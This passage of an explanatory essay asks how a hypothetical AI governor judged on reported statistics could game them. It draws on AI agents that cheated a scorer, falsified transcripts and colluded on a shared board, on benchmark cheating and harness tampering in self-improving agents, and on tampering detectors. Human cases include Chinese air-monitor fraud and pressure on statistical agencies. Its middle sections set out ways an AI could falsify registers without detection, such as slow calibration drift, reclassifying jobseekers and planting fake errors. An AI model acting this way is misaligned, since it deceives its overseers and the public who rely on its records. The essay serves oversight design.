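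These problems affect the percentages more than the basic finding, because the false entries are in the transcripts and the messages about deceiving the scorer are on the board.

### Agents that gave up their own results

Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the result of the agent that carried them out. For example, an agent might have to disable its own target, or end its run early to see how the scorer behaved. Some agents acted as recruiters and looked for others with little of their working budget left.

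One agent still had a very large budget when the others asked it to stop. It worried about losing its chance to pass, but agreed after deciding that it would probably fail anyway. Another promised to take part, tried to put it off for two hours, and gave in after receiving a message that the results would save hundreds of others.

The agents often gave up little by making these sacrifices, because many of them already expected to fail. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned during training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might also explain why they followed requests from the board.

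The panel could ask a copy of the AI governor to check the register and reward it separately, for example for the number of errors it finds, so that it gains nothing if the governor wins promotion. A causal influence diagram of the copy's reward would show no incentive to cover up the governor's tampering. But the agents on the board also had separate scores, and some still gave up their own for the group. Separate rewards are therefore weak evidence that two copies will act independently.

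The comparison is imperfect because all the agents on the board were looking for much the same thing, a way past the scorer, whereas a reviewing copy would be told to find fault. The investigation also offers some evidence about copies as reviewers, because GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed transcripts from agents that included copies of itself. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the reviewed agent's point of view without question, and they worried that this made its summaries too charitable. Most of those agents ran on the other model, so using a different model as the reviewer would not necessarily have solved the problem, at least when the same company had trained both.

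### Cheating in other tests

In late 2025, NIST, the US government's standards institute, described a wider pattern of cheating in agent evaluations. METR had seen models raise their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code, or by finding the answers used to check their work. Scale AI, another evaluator, caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked their access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. On a popular bug-fixing test, agents searched the project's history for information about later versions of the code.

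Looking up an answer is gaming and editing the scoring code is tampering, but NIST counts both as cheating. It classifies a solution as cheating if it violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model meant to cheat or should have known better, because that violation is enough to make the measurement invalid.

To measure cheating by AI models, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic altered common benchmarks so that a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. If AI governors followed the same pattern, the records of the most capable candidates would need the most checking.

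NIST also points out that loopholes distort comparisons between models, because models that keep to the intent of the instructions score lower than those that exploit the loopholes. Scrupulous systems lost out in the same way in the signal model.

### Agents that rewrite their own test harness

A cheat normally affects only one test, but self-improving agents can carry it forward because they repeatedly rewrite their own harness. The harness is the code around a language model that runs its tools, tests each new version, records the results and decides which version to keep. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for harness changes that made an agent seem better without improving it, or that broke rules about records and access. In one example, two lines in a long and mostly harmless change replaced the agent's measured accuracy with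 a perfect score just before the harness saved it.

The idea builds on earlier experiments with reward tampering. The audit cites studies in which models altered reward code, protected files or the tests meant to guard them, including *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024).

To choose an auditor, Wang and colleagues tested candidates on changes for which they knew the right answer. They took real changes from three self-improving systems and had an AI model insert pairs of edits, one tampered and one harmless, in the same place and with the same apparent purpose. The best auditor, Claude Opus 5, told the two apart with 90.4% accuracy when it was shown which lines to check. Finding the tampered lines without help was harder. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model that they chose for the main audit, found 74.9% of them and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits.

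They then ran Luna on the published records of five systems, four of which improve themselves. The fifth, ScientistOne, is an automated researcher that does not rewrite its own harness but can change the workspace where it does its tasks.

| System | Rounds with at least one flag | Flags per round | Flags carried by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | not known |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
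| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

These rates are based on flags from one AI auditor, Luna, and should be discounted somewhat for false alarms. If a round contained ten harmless edits and Luna wrongly flagged each with a probability of 6.3%, independently of the others, it would flag 48% of clean rounds. The real figure is probably lower, because the harmless edits in the test set closely resembled tampering and ordinary edits should cause fewer false alarms. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted cases, which would make the rates too low. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of its findings by hand, but the rates are still rough.

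The category is also broader than cheating. It includes, for example, a record that attributes a result to the wrong version of the agent. Edits count regardless of the agent's intent or their effect on its score. The audit therefore does not show that the best agents won *because* their harnesses had been tampered with.

In HyperAgents and DGM, some flagged edits from the first ten rounds were still present in the final agent after 80 to 100 rounds, because each new version inherited them from the last. An AI governor that could revise its own reporting procedures might make a similar change in its first year, while officials still approved every order, and keep the benefit until its last promotion. A review at that point would miss the change if it covered only the procedures revised since the previous promotion.

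In HyperAgents, 59% of the flags concerned the code that evaluates results. In ADAS, the largest share, 42%, concerned the code that runs the agent, so an inspector who watched only the evaluation code would have missed much of the problem there.

### Telling real success from faked readings

Wang's auditor could read the code changes, but an official often has only the measurements, all of which look good. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests how well detectors can identify tampering in this situation.

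Each case has several measurements of the same outcome. In the trusted cases, people understand what the AI did well enough to be sure that nobody tampered with the measurements. In the untrusted cases, tampering sometimes happened, but nobody knows in which ones. The detector has to separate real successes from fakes among the untrusted cases in which every measurement is positive. Its training includes no cases labelled as fakes.

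In the invented region, a case could be one closed entry in the jobseekers' register. The register shows that a woman has found work, payroll data show her wages, and the benefit office's records show that her claim has ended. The trusted cases are entries from the years when clerks handled every file, and the untrusted ones date from after the AI governor took over. Comparing the three records would expose the governor's tampering if it had altered only the register, but not if it had altered all three to agree.

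To predict accurately what the three records will show, an AI model may need to represent whether the woman has a job and whether somebody has changed the files. Roger and colleagues hoped to use that information, and several of their techniques train a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, to find it.

One probe learns from failed tampering. When the measurements in a case disagree, something like tampering has probably affected only some of them. The probe learns to recognise the model's internal activity in these cases. The researchers then apply it to cases where all the measurements agree, and it may detect signs of tampering there too. If a governor always altered all three files, the probe would have little to learn from.

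The researchers scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen real success higher than a randomly chosen fake. Guessing would score 50%. As an upper limit, they used a model trained on the true answers, which no official would have.

They built four datasets. In the simplest, short programs act on a virtual vault that holds a diamond, and three measurements indicate whether it is still there. A program can fool them by leaving a similar object behind or by changing how the vault reports its contents. Four techniques did better than simple methods such as training only on the trusted cases. (The paper contradicts itself on how close they came to the ceiling.)

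Another dataset, closer to the position of an AI governor, consists of stories in which an AI has to make a certain profit by a deadline and sometimes plans to fake it. GPT-4 predicted what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, phoning the bank and reviewing the transactions. The model trained on the true answers was nearly perfect at telling real profits from faked ones. The probe for evidence of tampering did best among the techniques but was much less accurate than that model, and some other methods tended to rate the fakes higher than the real successes.

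In a third dataset, the detector had to judge whether computer functions really worked or only passed their tests. None of the techniques closed much of the gap to the ceiling, and the simple methods beat the more elaborate ones. In the fourth dataset, an artificial text-rewriting exercise, results were above chance but again well below the ceiling.

In these experiments, the researchers made the fakes themselves or had GPT-4 write them. No AI chose to tamper or tried to avoid detection, so the detectors may do worse against a system that knows about them.

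Later detectors have improved on some problems. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detectors that flag cases where a model's internal activity differs from its activity on trusted cases. These worked well on some tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues thought the methods might suit low-stakes uses but would need to improve before anyone relied on them for high-stakes ones, and a promotion decision is high-stakes.

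*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports much better results on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model and set off by a particular trigger. In language models, its detector would rank a backdoored case as more anomalous than an ordinary one at least 98% of the time. But a planted backdoor is easier to detect than tampering that an AI devised itself, and there is only preliminary evidence that the method works on other anomalies.

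METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) provides more realistic material, with 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks. It focuses on cheating for reward and deliberate underperformance. METR told the models to misbehave in some runs, and found unprompted misbehaviour in others through unusual scores, keyword searches and reading by hand. A detector that does well on the unprompted examples could still miss cheating that produces an ordinary score and uses none of the keywords.

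Even an imperfect detector could help the assembly decide where to look. Suppose the AI governor's office closes 3,000 entries in a quarter, 100 of them falsely, and a detector catches 90% of the false ones while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It would flag 235 entries, of which 145 would be genuine closures. The flags would be far too unreliable to justify accusing anyone of fraud, but officials could visit the 235 people and ask whether they have a job.

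The same detector is riskier when used for training. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post that accompanied the 2023 datasets, suggests that if people could reliably elicit what an AI knows about tampering, they could train it not to tamper. Training with a less reliable detector would penalise only the tampering it catches, and the AI could learn to avoid detection instead. Making promotion depend on the detector's result creates a similar problem, because the governor then gains by deceiving the detector as well as by altering the register.

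## Falsifying records and sensors at the source

A statistical office can only compile the records it receives, so even an honest office will publish false figures if somebody has falsified the register entries or air readings it uses.

In the invented region, the AI governor could change a monitor's calibration so that it shows 20 micrograms of dust per cubic metre when the air contains 25. It could also leave the monitor alone and send street-washing lorries past it every morning. In the jobseekers' register, it could record a lost job under another heading, such as "started a training course", or leave it out.

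The governor could also choose when to measure. Suppose the air pollution limit is an average of 25 micrograms over the quarter, and the quarter has 84 days at 22 micrograms and six smoggy days at 80. The true average is 25.9, which is over the limit. If the governor uses the weather forecast to schedule the monitors' maintenance for the six smoggy days, the recorded average falls to 22, even though every reading is accurate.

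The closest human precedent comes from China, where officials' careers have depended partly on results that they or their subordinates reported.

### When China automated its air monitors

China's central government automated air monitoring partly because it suspected local officials of tampering with the readings. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He et al., 2022) measured how reported pollution changed when each city switched.

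The study used a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a jump in pollution readings on the day a city changed its monitoring system. The researcher fits one line to the readings before that day and another to the readings after it, then measures the gap between the lines on that day. The air itself is unlikely to get much dirtier on exactly that day, so a large gap probably comes from the change in monitoring. Comparing the year before with the year after would have revealed little, because factories open and close, winters differ and traffic grows. Cities also switched on different days, so a single national event, such as a holiday or a cold spell, is unlikely to have caused all the jumps.

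A study by Greenstone and colleagues covered 654 air pollution monitoring stations in 123 cities, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022). Reported PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) rose by 35% immediately after automation and stayed higher. The estimated change was positive in more than 70% of the cities, and the rise was statistically significant in 33, so the problem was not confined to a few places.

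The design gives good evidence that the switch caused the rise, but weaker evidence of how much was due to tampering. Automation changed the equipment as well as officials' access to the data. If the new instruments gave higher readings than the old methods for the same air, reported pollution would have jumped even in a city with honest officials. A constant difference between instruments would have produced a similar jump everywhere, whereas the estimates varied a good deal between cities. But the old methods may also have varied between cities, and some of the spread is noise. Tampering probably accounts for much of the 35%, but the exact share can't be determined from the jump alone.

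The jump could also understate the problem, because it measures only the false reporting that automation stopped, not any tampering that continued afterwards.

Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after automation, and such searches strongly predict purchases. Residents had apparently been buying too little protection because the published figures were too low. Residents of the invented region would face the same risk, since they would read the same air figures as the promotion panel.

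### Cotton in the samplers

The practice continued after monitoring was automated. In Xi'an, a city in north-western China, officials interfered with an automated station that sent readings to a national monitoring centre every hour. An outside company maintained the station, and nobody else could enter without permission. InforMEA, a UN-backed portal on environmental law, summarises the court's judgment.

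In February 2016 the station moved to the roof of a university building. A local official named Li used the move to get its key and memorise the password to its monitors. He and others then repeatedly stuffed cotton yarn into the sampling machines, which restricted the airflow and lowered the readings.

The national centre noticed unusually low figures during an audit on 5 March. Between 7 and 10 p.m. that day, the station's PM10 reading fell by 41%, from 361 to 213, while nearby stations rose by an average of 14%. The next afternoon its reading more than doubled in an hour, from 188 to 426, while the others hardly changed. The men deleted surveillance footage from the station, but the centre already had the hourly readings.

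The court sentenced five people to between 15 and 22 months in prison. One of them, surnamed He, argued that he had only known what the others were doing and asked for a lower pollution index. He received 19 months, a longer sentence than three of the men who had interfered with the samplers. An AI governor could make the same request of its staff, and might not know or ask how they met it. In a separate case, the head of another Xi'an district's environmental bureau went to prison for using cotton balls on a monitor, according to Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi'an Air Pollution Readings* (2018).

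Other officials changed the air around the monitor. In the city of Xinyu, they used truck-mounted mist cannons, which spray fine droplets to clear dust, near a monitoring station. According to *Cities used cannons to improve air quality data* (Zheng, 2018), the environment ministry said that local leaders had felt "great pressure about the air quality assessment". The officials received demerit points that would count against future promotions, and the driver of the water truck lost his job, according to Caixin's *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (2018). In Shizuishan, water from a mist cannon ran down the building under the monitor and froze. Photographs of the icy building then spread online, according to China Daily's *Frozen water offers evidence of deception*.

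Spraying a monitor is tampering because the monitor then samples air unlike the district's. But many Chinese cities also use mist cannons to clean the air, so intent is hard to prove. The ministry avoided having to prove intent by treating spraying at a sampling point as interference even if officials denied tampering or the data barely changed, according to TRT World's *China punishes officials for tampering with air quality readings*. The assembly could copy this rule. An AI governor that plans street cleaning could have a sensible reason for every route that passes a monitor, and the rule would make those reasons irrelevant.

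### Leaders who could still be promoted

In 2016 the Chinese ministry took the monitoring stations away from local governments and paid six private firms to run them. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that cities responded by giving other business to the firms that ran their monitors. The probability that a city had given its assigned firm a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%.

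After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported less pollution, but satellite measurements showed no change. Officials also enforced air pollution rules less against factories within 15 kilometres of a monitor, while their enforcement of noise and water rules didn't change in the same way. By a rough calculation, collusion undid between 65% and 130% of any improvement from the reform in the cities that signed these contracts. The data contain no record of collusion, so Fisman and colleagues infer it from the timing. Satellite measurements are also much less precise than ground measurements, though false calibration on the ground can't affect them.

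The comparison by age is the most useful part of their study for judging a staged handover. Senior city leaders must retire at 60 and need at least three years left when they take a new post, so those over 57 at the time of the National People's Congress could no longer win promotion. The increase in contracts came from cities whose leaders were 57 or younger, and Fisman and colleagues found no effect among those aged 58 and over. Older leaders may differ in other ways, but such a sharp cutoff suggests that the prospect of promotion was a large part of the motive.

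In September 2026 China's environment minister said that fraud by monitoring agencies was still a serious problem, according to Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026). A new environmental code, which took effect the month before, explicitly bans interfering with sampling, altering monitoring conditions and fabricating records.

### Mayors judged by births

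*The limits of meritocracy* (Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang, 2019) examined whether false numbers led to the wrong promotions, which the air studies don't show. It covered 697 Chinese mayors between 1985 and 2000 and looked at how well they enforced the one-child policy, one of the top priorities in judging officials. Officials enforced the policy with fines, sterilisation and coerced abortions, so a "good" result here means only that the mayor met the government's aim.

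The government set a target for natural increase, which is births minus deaths per 1,000 people. Local workers kept cards on women of childbearing age and recorded the births of their children. The mayor's administration added up the births and sent the total to the province. The local workers' pay and careers did not explicitly depend on the totals, but the mayor's did, so the mayor was most likely responsible for the falsification.

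Suárez Serrato and colleagues later reconstructed the births from census data, which provincial governments could see only in census years. They then compared how well the reported figures and the census-based figures predicted promotion.

| | Mayors' reports | Census data |
|---|---|---|
| Average natural increase per 1,000 people | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| Share of results below the target | 80% | 74% |
| Change in yearly chance of promotion for each 1 per 1,000 below the target | +1.7 points | −0.2 points |

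The last row covers only mayors who reported meeting the target. Among them, reporting a rate 1 per 1,000 lower raised a mayor's chance of promotion by about 13% of the average chance, roughly as much as a 10% increase in the local economy. The census figure had no detectable effect on promotion.

The evidence that the reports had an effect is moderate. The 1.7-point estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and there was no effect across the full sample of mayors. A test of whether the reported result mattered more than the census result gave a p-value of 0.07, meaning a gap this large would appear about 7% of the time if the two mattered equally. Another method, based on changes in the targets, gave a larger but equally uncertain estimate of 2.8 points.

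The census estimate holds the reported result constant, so on its own it shows only that real success gave a mayor no advantage beyond what the report already contained. A mayor could still have gained from real success by reporting it. But Suárez Serrato and colleagues also found that promoted mayors did no better in the census than the others, and they conclude that the system in effect promoted mayors at random. That may be too strong, because errors in the census data would make a real link between success and promotion harder to detect.

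The provincial governments knew that mayors lied. A 1992 survey had found that reports understated birth rates by 18%. As in the signal model above, knowing the average understatement didn't tell them which mayors had lied most. The mayors who missed their targets also misreported less, probably because no believable lie would have won them promotion. In the region, an AI governor with 9% unemployment might therefore keep an honest register, while one with 5.3% has much more to gain by changing a few entries. A clean audit in a bad year would be weak evidence that the register is honest in a year when the governor nearly passes.

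In the years before a census or fertility survey, the gap between real and reported birth rates narrowed by about 0.3 per 1,000, mostly because births fell rather than because reports became more honest. The mayors enforced the policy harder when they expected a check. Announcing an audit might likewise get the assembly more real jobs, but it might also produce 3,000 park-sweeping jobs that last only for the week of the audit.

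Local authorities also reported what share of births had official permission, and often gave figures of 98–99%. The government left this measure out of the mayors' evaluations because it was too unreliable. It is much harder to verify whether a birth had permission than whether it happened. Similarly, an official checking the jobseekers' register can find out fairly easily whether a man has a job, but not whether he has stopped looking for one.

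### One system that keeps all the records

The Xi'an officials were caught because they could tamper with one station but not its neighbours. An AI governor that runs the whole sensor network could alter every monitor at once.

Suppose the AI governor multiplies every reading in the region by 0.9. If the true level at one station rises 14%, from 316 to 361, the reported level also rises 14%, from 284 to 325. The ratio and correlation between any two stations' readings also stay the same, so an auditor who compares each station with its neighbours would not detect the change.

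A sudden 10% drop in readings at every station would still look odd, and a regression discontinuity design could detect it. But if the governor lowers the calibration by 0.3% a month, the readings will be about 10% too low after three years, without a jump on any day. If another authority runs the monitors just outside the region, their readings would slowly diverge from those inside it, but somebody would have to compare them to notice. A government can also close independent monitors. The US government published air readings from more than 80 embassies and consulates until it closed the programme in March 2025, according to TPR's *Air pollution spiked after the Trump administration stopped embassy monitoring* (2026).

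Employment records are harder to falsify consistently because they are tied to real people and payments. If the AI governor invents a job for an unemployed woman, it also has to invent an employer, a wage and a tax payment. Her benefits should then stop, and she will complain if they do. If the governor keeps paying her, the payments contradict the record that her benefit claim is closed. With 3,000 invented jobs at 2,000 a month and a tax rate of 20%, the treasury's bank account would receive 1.2 million less each month than the tax records show.

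The governor can avoid most of these problems with a different lie. It could record 3,000 unemployed people as "no longer looking for work", choosing those who receive no benefits, such as young people living with their parents. Nobody expects them to have a wage, a tax payment or a claim, so an official who compared the false entries with the payroll and benefit files would find no mismatch, without the governor having to alter those files. Official unemployment would fall to 50,000 out of 997,000, or just over 5.0%, and another 158 such entries would bring it within the limit.

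Falsified records can also match too well. If delays and typing errors normally cause 4% of payroll and register entries to disagree, an auditor would expect about 120 disagreements in a batch of 3,000 jobs. If the jobs are invented and the auditor finds no disagreements, that is a reason to look further. A capable system could add errors, but it would have to know which patterns the auditor checks.

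People who falsify records on this scale usually need accomplices. Suppose each person who knows about a fraud has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. Five people would keep the secret 59% of the time, but 40 people would keep it only 1.5% of the time. Changing thousands of files by hand in a job centre, a payroll office and a benefit office might well take 40 clerks. An AI governor that runs all three offices' systems can change the files without clerks, so the assembly loses the chance that one of them will report the fraud.

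No AI is known to have altered a government's records in this way, and the OpenAI agents described above managed to falsify their transcripts only in small, obvious ways. But the access an AI would need is becoming more common. In March 2026, a Chinese ministry official said that AI and other digital tools were deeply embedded in the entire environmental monitoring process (Ma, 2026, *AI Brings Disruptive Changes to Environmental Monitoring in China, Ministry Official Says*). On-site checks fell by nearly 40% in 2025, while inspectors found problems at a higher rate (Caixin, 2026, *China Uses Satellites and AI to Ramp Up Pollution Crackdown*). Officials credit better detection, and they may be right, but if inspectors mostly visit the sites that AI picks out, the higher rate is little evidence of what they would have found at the others.

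### Logs that somebody else keeps

Computers can also make falsification easier to trace. A clerk who rewrites a paper card can burn the old one, but an electronic register can send another organisation a copy of every change as it happens, with the time, the account responsible, and the old and new values. The AI governor then can't secretly change old entries, because an official could rebuild the register as it stood on any day and list every entry that has changed since.

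Deleting footage at the Xi'an station did not change the hourly readings that were already in Beijing. Investigators also saw none of the OpenAI agents erase an earlier entry from a transcript.

A log protects a record from tampering only after the record arrives. The Xi'an centre received exactly what the station measured, but the readings were false because officials had blocked the air sampler with cotton. If the AI governor sets a monitor to read 10% too low, an outside log will preserve the wrong numbers. The log therefore also has to cover calibration settings and maintenance times, and even then it won't show whether a lorry washed the road near the monitor to keep dust down.

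An AI governor also has legitimate reasons to change the register thousands of times a quarter. The log would show that it closed a man's entry and gave "no longer looking" as the reason, but somebody would still have to ask him whether that was true, perhaps as part of a random recheck. Officials could use the log to decide whom to ask first, such as the people whose entries were closed for that reason if their share of closures rose from 10% to 30% in the quarter before a promotion vote.

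The outside copy also has to start before the AI governor gets access to the register. Otherwise it will include any changes the governor has already made.

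## Controlling the agency that compiles the statistics

A statistical office can publish a misleading unemployment rate even from an unfalsified register, because someone still decides whom to count, when to publish and how many staff check the work. Governments have influenced figures without inventing any by replacing the people in charge, changing definitions, looking at results early, withholding or ending a series, cutting budgets and prosecuting statisticians. An AI governor without access to the register could still try some of these methods, and it might also be doing part of the office's work.

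### Argentina's inflation figures

In January 2007 Argentina's government removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistics institute. The commerce secretary, Guillermo Moreno, had been pressing INDEC to name the shops where it collected prices, although the law kept those names confidential. Anyone who knows the names can pressure those shops to hold down the prices in the index while other prices keep rising.

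The government had both political and financial reasons to want low reported inflation, since payments on part of its debt rose with the official index. Over the next few years, INDEC reported inflation of around 10% a year, while private economists often estimated more than twice that. Indexes built from online prices also contradicted INDEC's figures.

In 2011 Moreno's office used a fair-trading law to fine private consultancies 500,000 pesos each, worth more than $100,000 at the time, for publishing their own estimates. It argued that their methods were unsound. Opposition members of Congress began publishing an average of the private estimates, because parliamentary immunity protected them from the fines. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its data, the first time it had done so to any member.

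The price index also distorted the poverty rate, because the poverty line depends on the cost of food and other basics. INDEC put poverty at 4.7% in the first half of 2013, while researchers at the Catholic University of Argentina estimated it at about a quarter of the population. The government then stopped publishing the series. An AI governor that understated unemployment could have a similar reason to end a survey of household incomes, because the survey would show families getting poorer while official figures showed more of them in work.

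INDEC began to recover after voters chose a new government at the end of 2015. Bevacqua came back, the institute rebuilt its price index, and the IMF lifted its censure in 2016. After the last stage of a handover, the people of the invented region might not be able to vote out their government.

### The statistician whom Greece prosecuted

Argentina's government punished outsiders for contradicting the official figure. Greece prosecuted the head of its statistical agency for publishing a correct figure.

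Andreas Georgiou, an economist from the IMF, took over Greece's new statistics agency, ELSTAT, in 2010, after its predecessor had lost all credibility. He put the government's 2009 deficit at 15.4% of GDP, according to bankingnews.gr's *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026). The previous official estimate was 13.6%. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, accepted the new figure, but Georgiou's accusers said he had inflated it to justify harsher austerity.

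He was never convicted on the charge of inflating the deficit, but in 2017 a court gave him a suspended two-year sentence for breach of duty because he had published the figures without first putting them to a vote of the agency's board. A board vote is an odd safeguard for deficit figures, because the members can outvote a statistician who has added up the accounts correctly.

Greece's Supreme Court has now annulled Georgiou's conviction, after what Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) called 15 years of persecution. During those years, any statistician considering an unwelcome revision could see that they might be treated the same way. Understating the deficit would probably have been much safer for Georgiou personally.

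According to the newsletter Platypus Economics, a 1937 Soviet census counted fewer people than the government wanted, largely because of famine. The government suppressed the results and shot the men who had run the census.

### Definitions, timing and money

Most pressure on statistical agencies is less dramatic, and some of it can be reasonably justified. In 1982 Britain changed its unemployment count from people registered for work to people claiming unemployment benefits. Benefit records were easier to process by computer, and registration had become voluntary. The change also cut the official count by roughly 190,000. Like the invented region's proposal to leave trainees out of the labour force, it was both defensible and convenient for the government.

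Ministers can also choose an agency's methods. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department banned the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates GDP, from using "noise infusion", which adds small random errors to published figures so that nobody can work out an individual's answers. The agencies must now favor merging categories instead, and may leave figures out only as a last resort, according to the Data Foundation's *DAO 216-26 Fact Sheet* (2026).

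The order's stated aim is "accurate and objective information", and adding deliberate errors does make a figure less accurate. But scientists have generally supported the technique because it lets an agency publish detail about small places and groups, as a Brookings analysis explains. On 4 August the Census Bureau indefinitely delayed data from its American Community Survey. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) connect the delay to the order in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* A government can therefore lose track of a small town's poverty rate even if nobody meant to hide it.

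A government can also use its control of the agency to delay or withhold figures. Platypus Economics gives the example of Brazil under Jair Bolsonaro, whose government delayed its daily Covid figures until after the evening news and then withdrew the cumulative totals. Venezuela's government stopped publishing inflation statistics as prices soared.

Early access gives officials time to prepare for a number, even if they cannot alter it. In June 2018 Donald Trump received the monthly jobs report the evening before its release. About an hour before it was published, he wrote on Twitter that he was looking forward to it, which traders correctly took as a sign of good news. Britain's Office for National Statistics had ended ministers' routine access to its figures 24 hours before release in 2017.

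An AI governor that sees the figures before publication could ask the statistical office to recheck the register whenever the rate came out at 5.1%, but never when it came out at 4.9%. Even if each recheck were honest, the office would correct errors that had raised the rate more often than errors that had lowered it, so the published series would be too low.

Budget cuts are the hardest of these methods to interpret, because governments also cut budgets for ordinary reasons. According to the American Statistical Association, eight US statistical agencies have lost at least 18% of their purchasing power since the 2009 fiscal year, a period in which both parties governed.

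### The United States since August 2025

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that employers had added just over 70,000 jobs in July. It also lowered its earlier estimates for May and June by 258,000. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, within hours, according to CBS News' *Trump nominates government economist to lead Bureau of Labor Statistics*.

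Trump's case was partly that the bureau was unreliable. He pointed out that it had overstated job growth by about 818,000 in its figures up to March 2024, and by 112,000 just before that year's election. He also claimed that McEntarfer had "faked" the earlier figures to help Kamala Harris, and that the July 2025 figures were "RIGGED" to make him look bad.

The complaint about large revisions has some basis. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) ranks the revision of 258,000 as the 28th largest of 482 since 1985. The bureau also had a problem with falling response rates. Around 90% of households answered the monthly employment survey in 2013, and fewer than 70% did in 2025. Participation in the separate survey of employers, which produces the job counts, fell from about 60% before the pandemic to less than 45%.

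But the bureau revises its figures because some responses arrive late, and an honest agency should publish a revision when those responses differ from the early ones. The timing also counts against the claim that the bureau committed fraud to help Harris. Under McEntarfer, it announced the 818,000 correction, which was unfavorable to Harris, in August 2024, more than two months before the election.

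Former commissioners did not believe the claim either. William Beach, whom Trump appointed in his first term, called the dismissal groundless. He said on CNN that staff finish and lock the numbers before the commissioner sees them. Bloom and colleagues, including former commissioner Erica Groshen, write that the administration has never presented evidence of manipulation or incompetence.

Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, an economist at a conservative think tank and a critic of the bureau, to replace McEntarfer, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, who had worked at the bureau since 2015. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that he told senators he would be the bureau's only political appointee, and that career staff would approve any change of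 method and announce it in advance.

Nothing suggests that the bureau's figures have since shifted in the president's favor. On the day Matsumoto was confirmed, the bureau published its largest downward revisions since those that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal. Four months later it reported a loss of 6,000 jobs in November and lowered its earlier figures by another 78,000, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November*.

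The damage to the bureau's capacity is clearer. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. It collected fewer consumer prices and ended about 350 producer price indexes because it lacked resources. A 43-day government shutdown also stopped it from collecting the data for the October 2025 unemployment rate, the first such gap in its history. Mutikani reports chronic underfunding under both parties as well as the mass layoffs and resignations of 2025, so a single motive would not explain the decline.

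The administration also closed the boards of outside experts that had advised the bureau and the Commerce Department on economic data. Its plan to reclassify about 50,000 federal employees would make them easier to dismiss. Groshen fears that the plan will include statisticians, who do not make policy but produce numbers that affect it. If they are included, Matsumoto's assurance about career staff will be less reliable.

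### What the Commerce Department's directive changed

The Commerce Department's *Scientific Integrity* (2026), a directive that took effect on 19 August, replaced a January 2025 policy that said officials must not suppress, delay or alter scientific findings for political purposes. The new directive omits that language, according to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*, which compared the texts. The department did not respond to NPR's questions.

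The revision came a day after the Census Bureau published an unsigned report on voting by non-citizens. Robert Santos, a former Census director nominated by President Biden, told NPR that career experts had played no part in the report. He thought the department might have changed the policy to fit what it had just done, but the timing alone doesn't prove that.

The new directive forbids political appointees, as well as scientists, from falsifying research, which includes omitting data or results so that the research record is inaccurate. It also leaves in force a 2018 law that led to a separate rule requiring statistical agencies to produce data free from undue influence. Platypus Economics therefore goes too far in concluding that the White House can suppress uncomfortable numbers under the new rules.

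The directive no longer covers pressure that does not involve fabricating or falsifying results. For example, it does not cover an appointee holding back an accurate report for six months. A statistician who complained about the delay would have to rely on the separate rule or on other laws.

The directive also gives a good deal of control to the officer who judges complaints. This officer reports to the Deputy Secretary, a political appointee, and can dismiss a complaint after a preliminary review. If the complaint goes ahead, the officer selects the five members of the investigating committee and makes the final decision on their findings. An agency with its own procedures can investigate complaints itself. Complaints about people working directly under the Secretary or Deputy Secretary go to the department's inspector general, which matters because those people are well placed to pressure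 an agency.

The directive doesn't apply to the BLS, which publishes the unemployment rate, because the bureau belongs to the Labor Department. But the American Statistical Association reports that the administration has proposed moving the bureau to Commerce, where the directive would apply to it.

### The price of a dismissal

Bloom and colleagues tried to estimate what McEntarfer's dismissal cost the economy with an event study, which compares a measure shortly before and after an event. They used the Economic Policy Uncertainty index, which tracks the share of newspaper articles containing terms related to that subject. Its average rose by 126.8 points, from 251.2 in the week before 1 August to 378.0 in the week that began that day.

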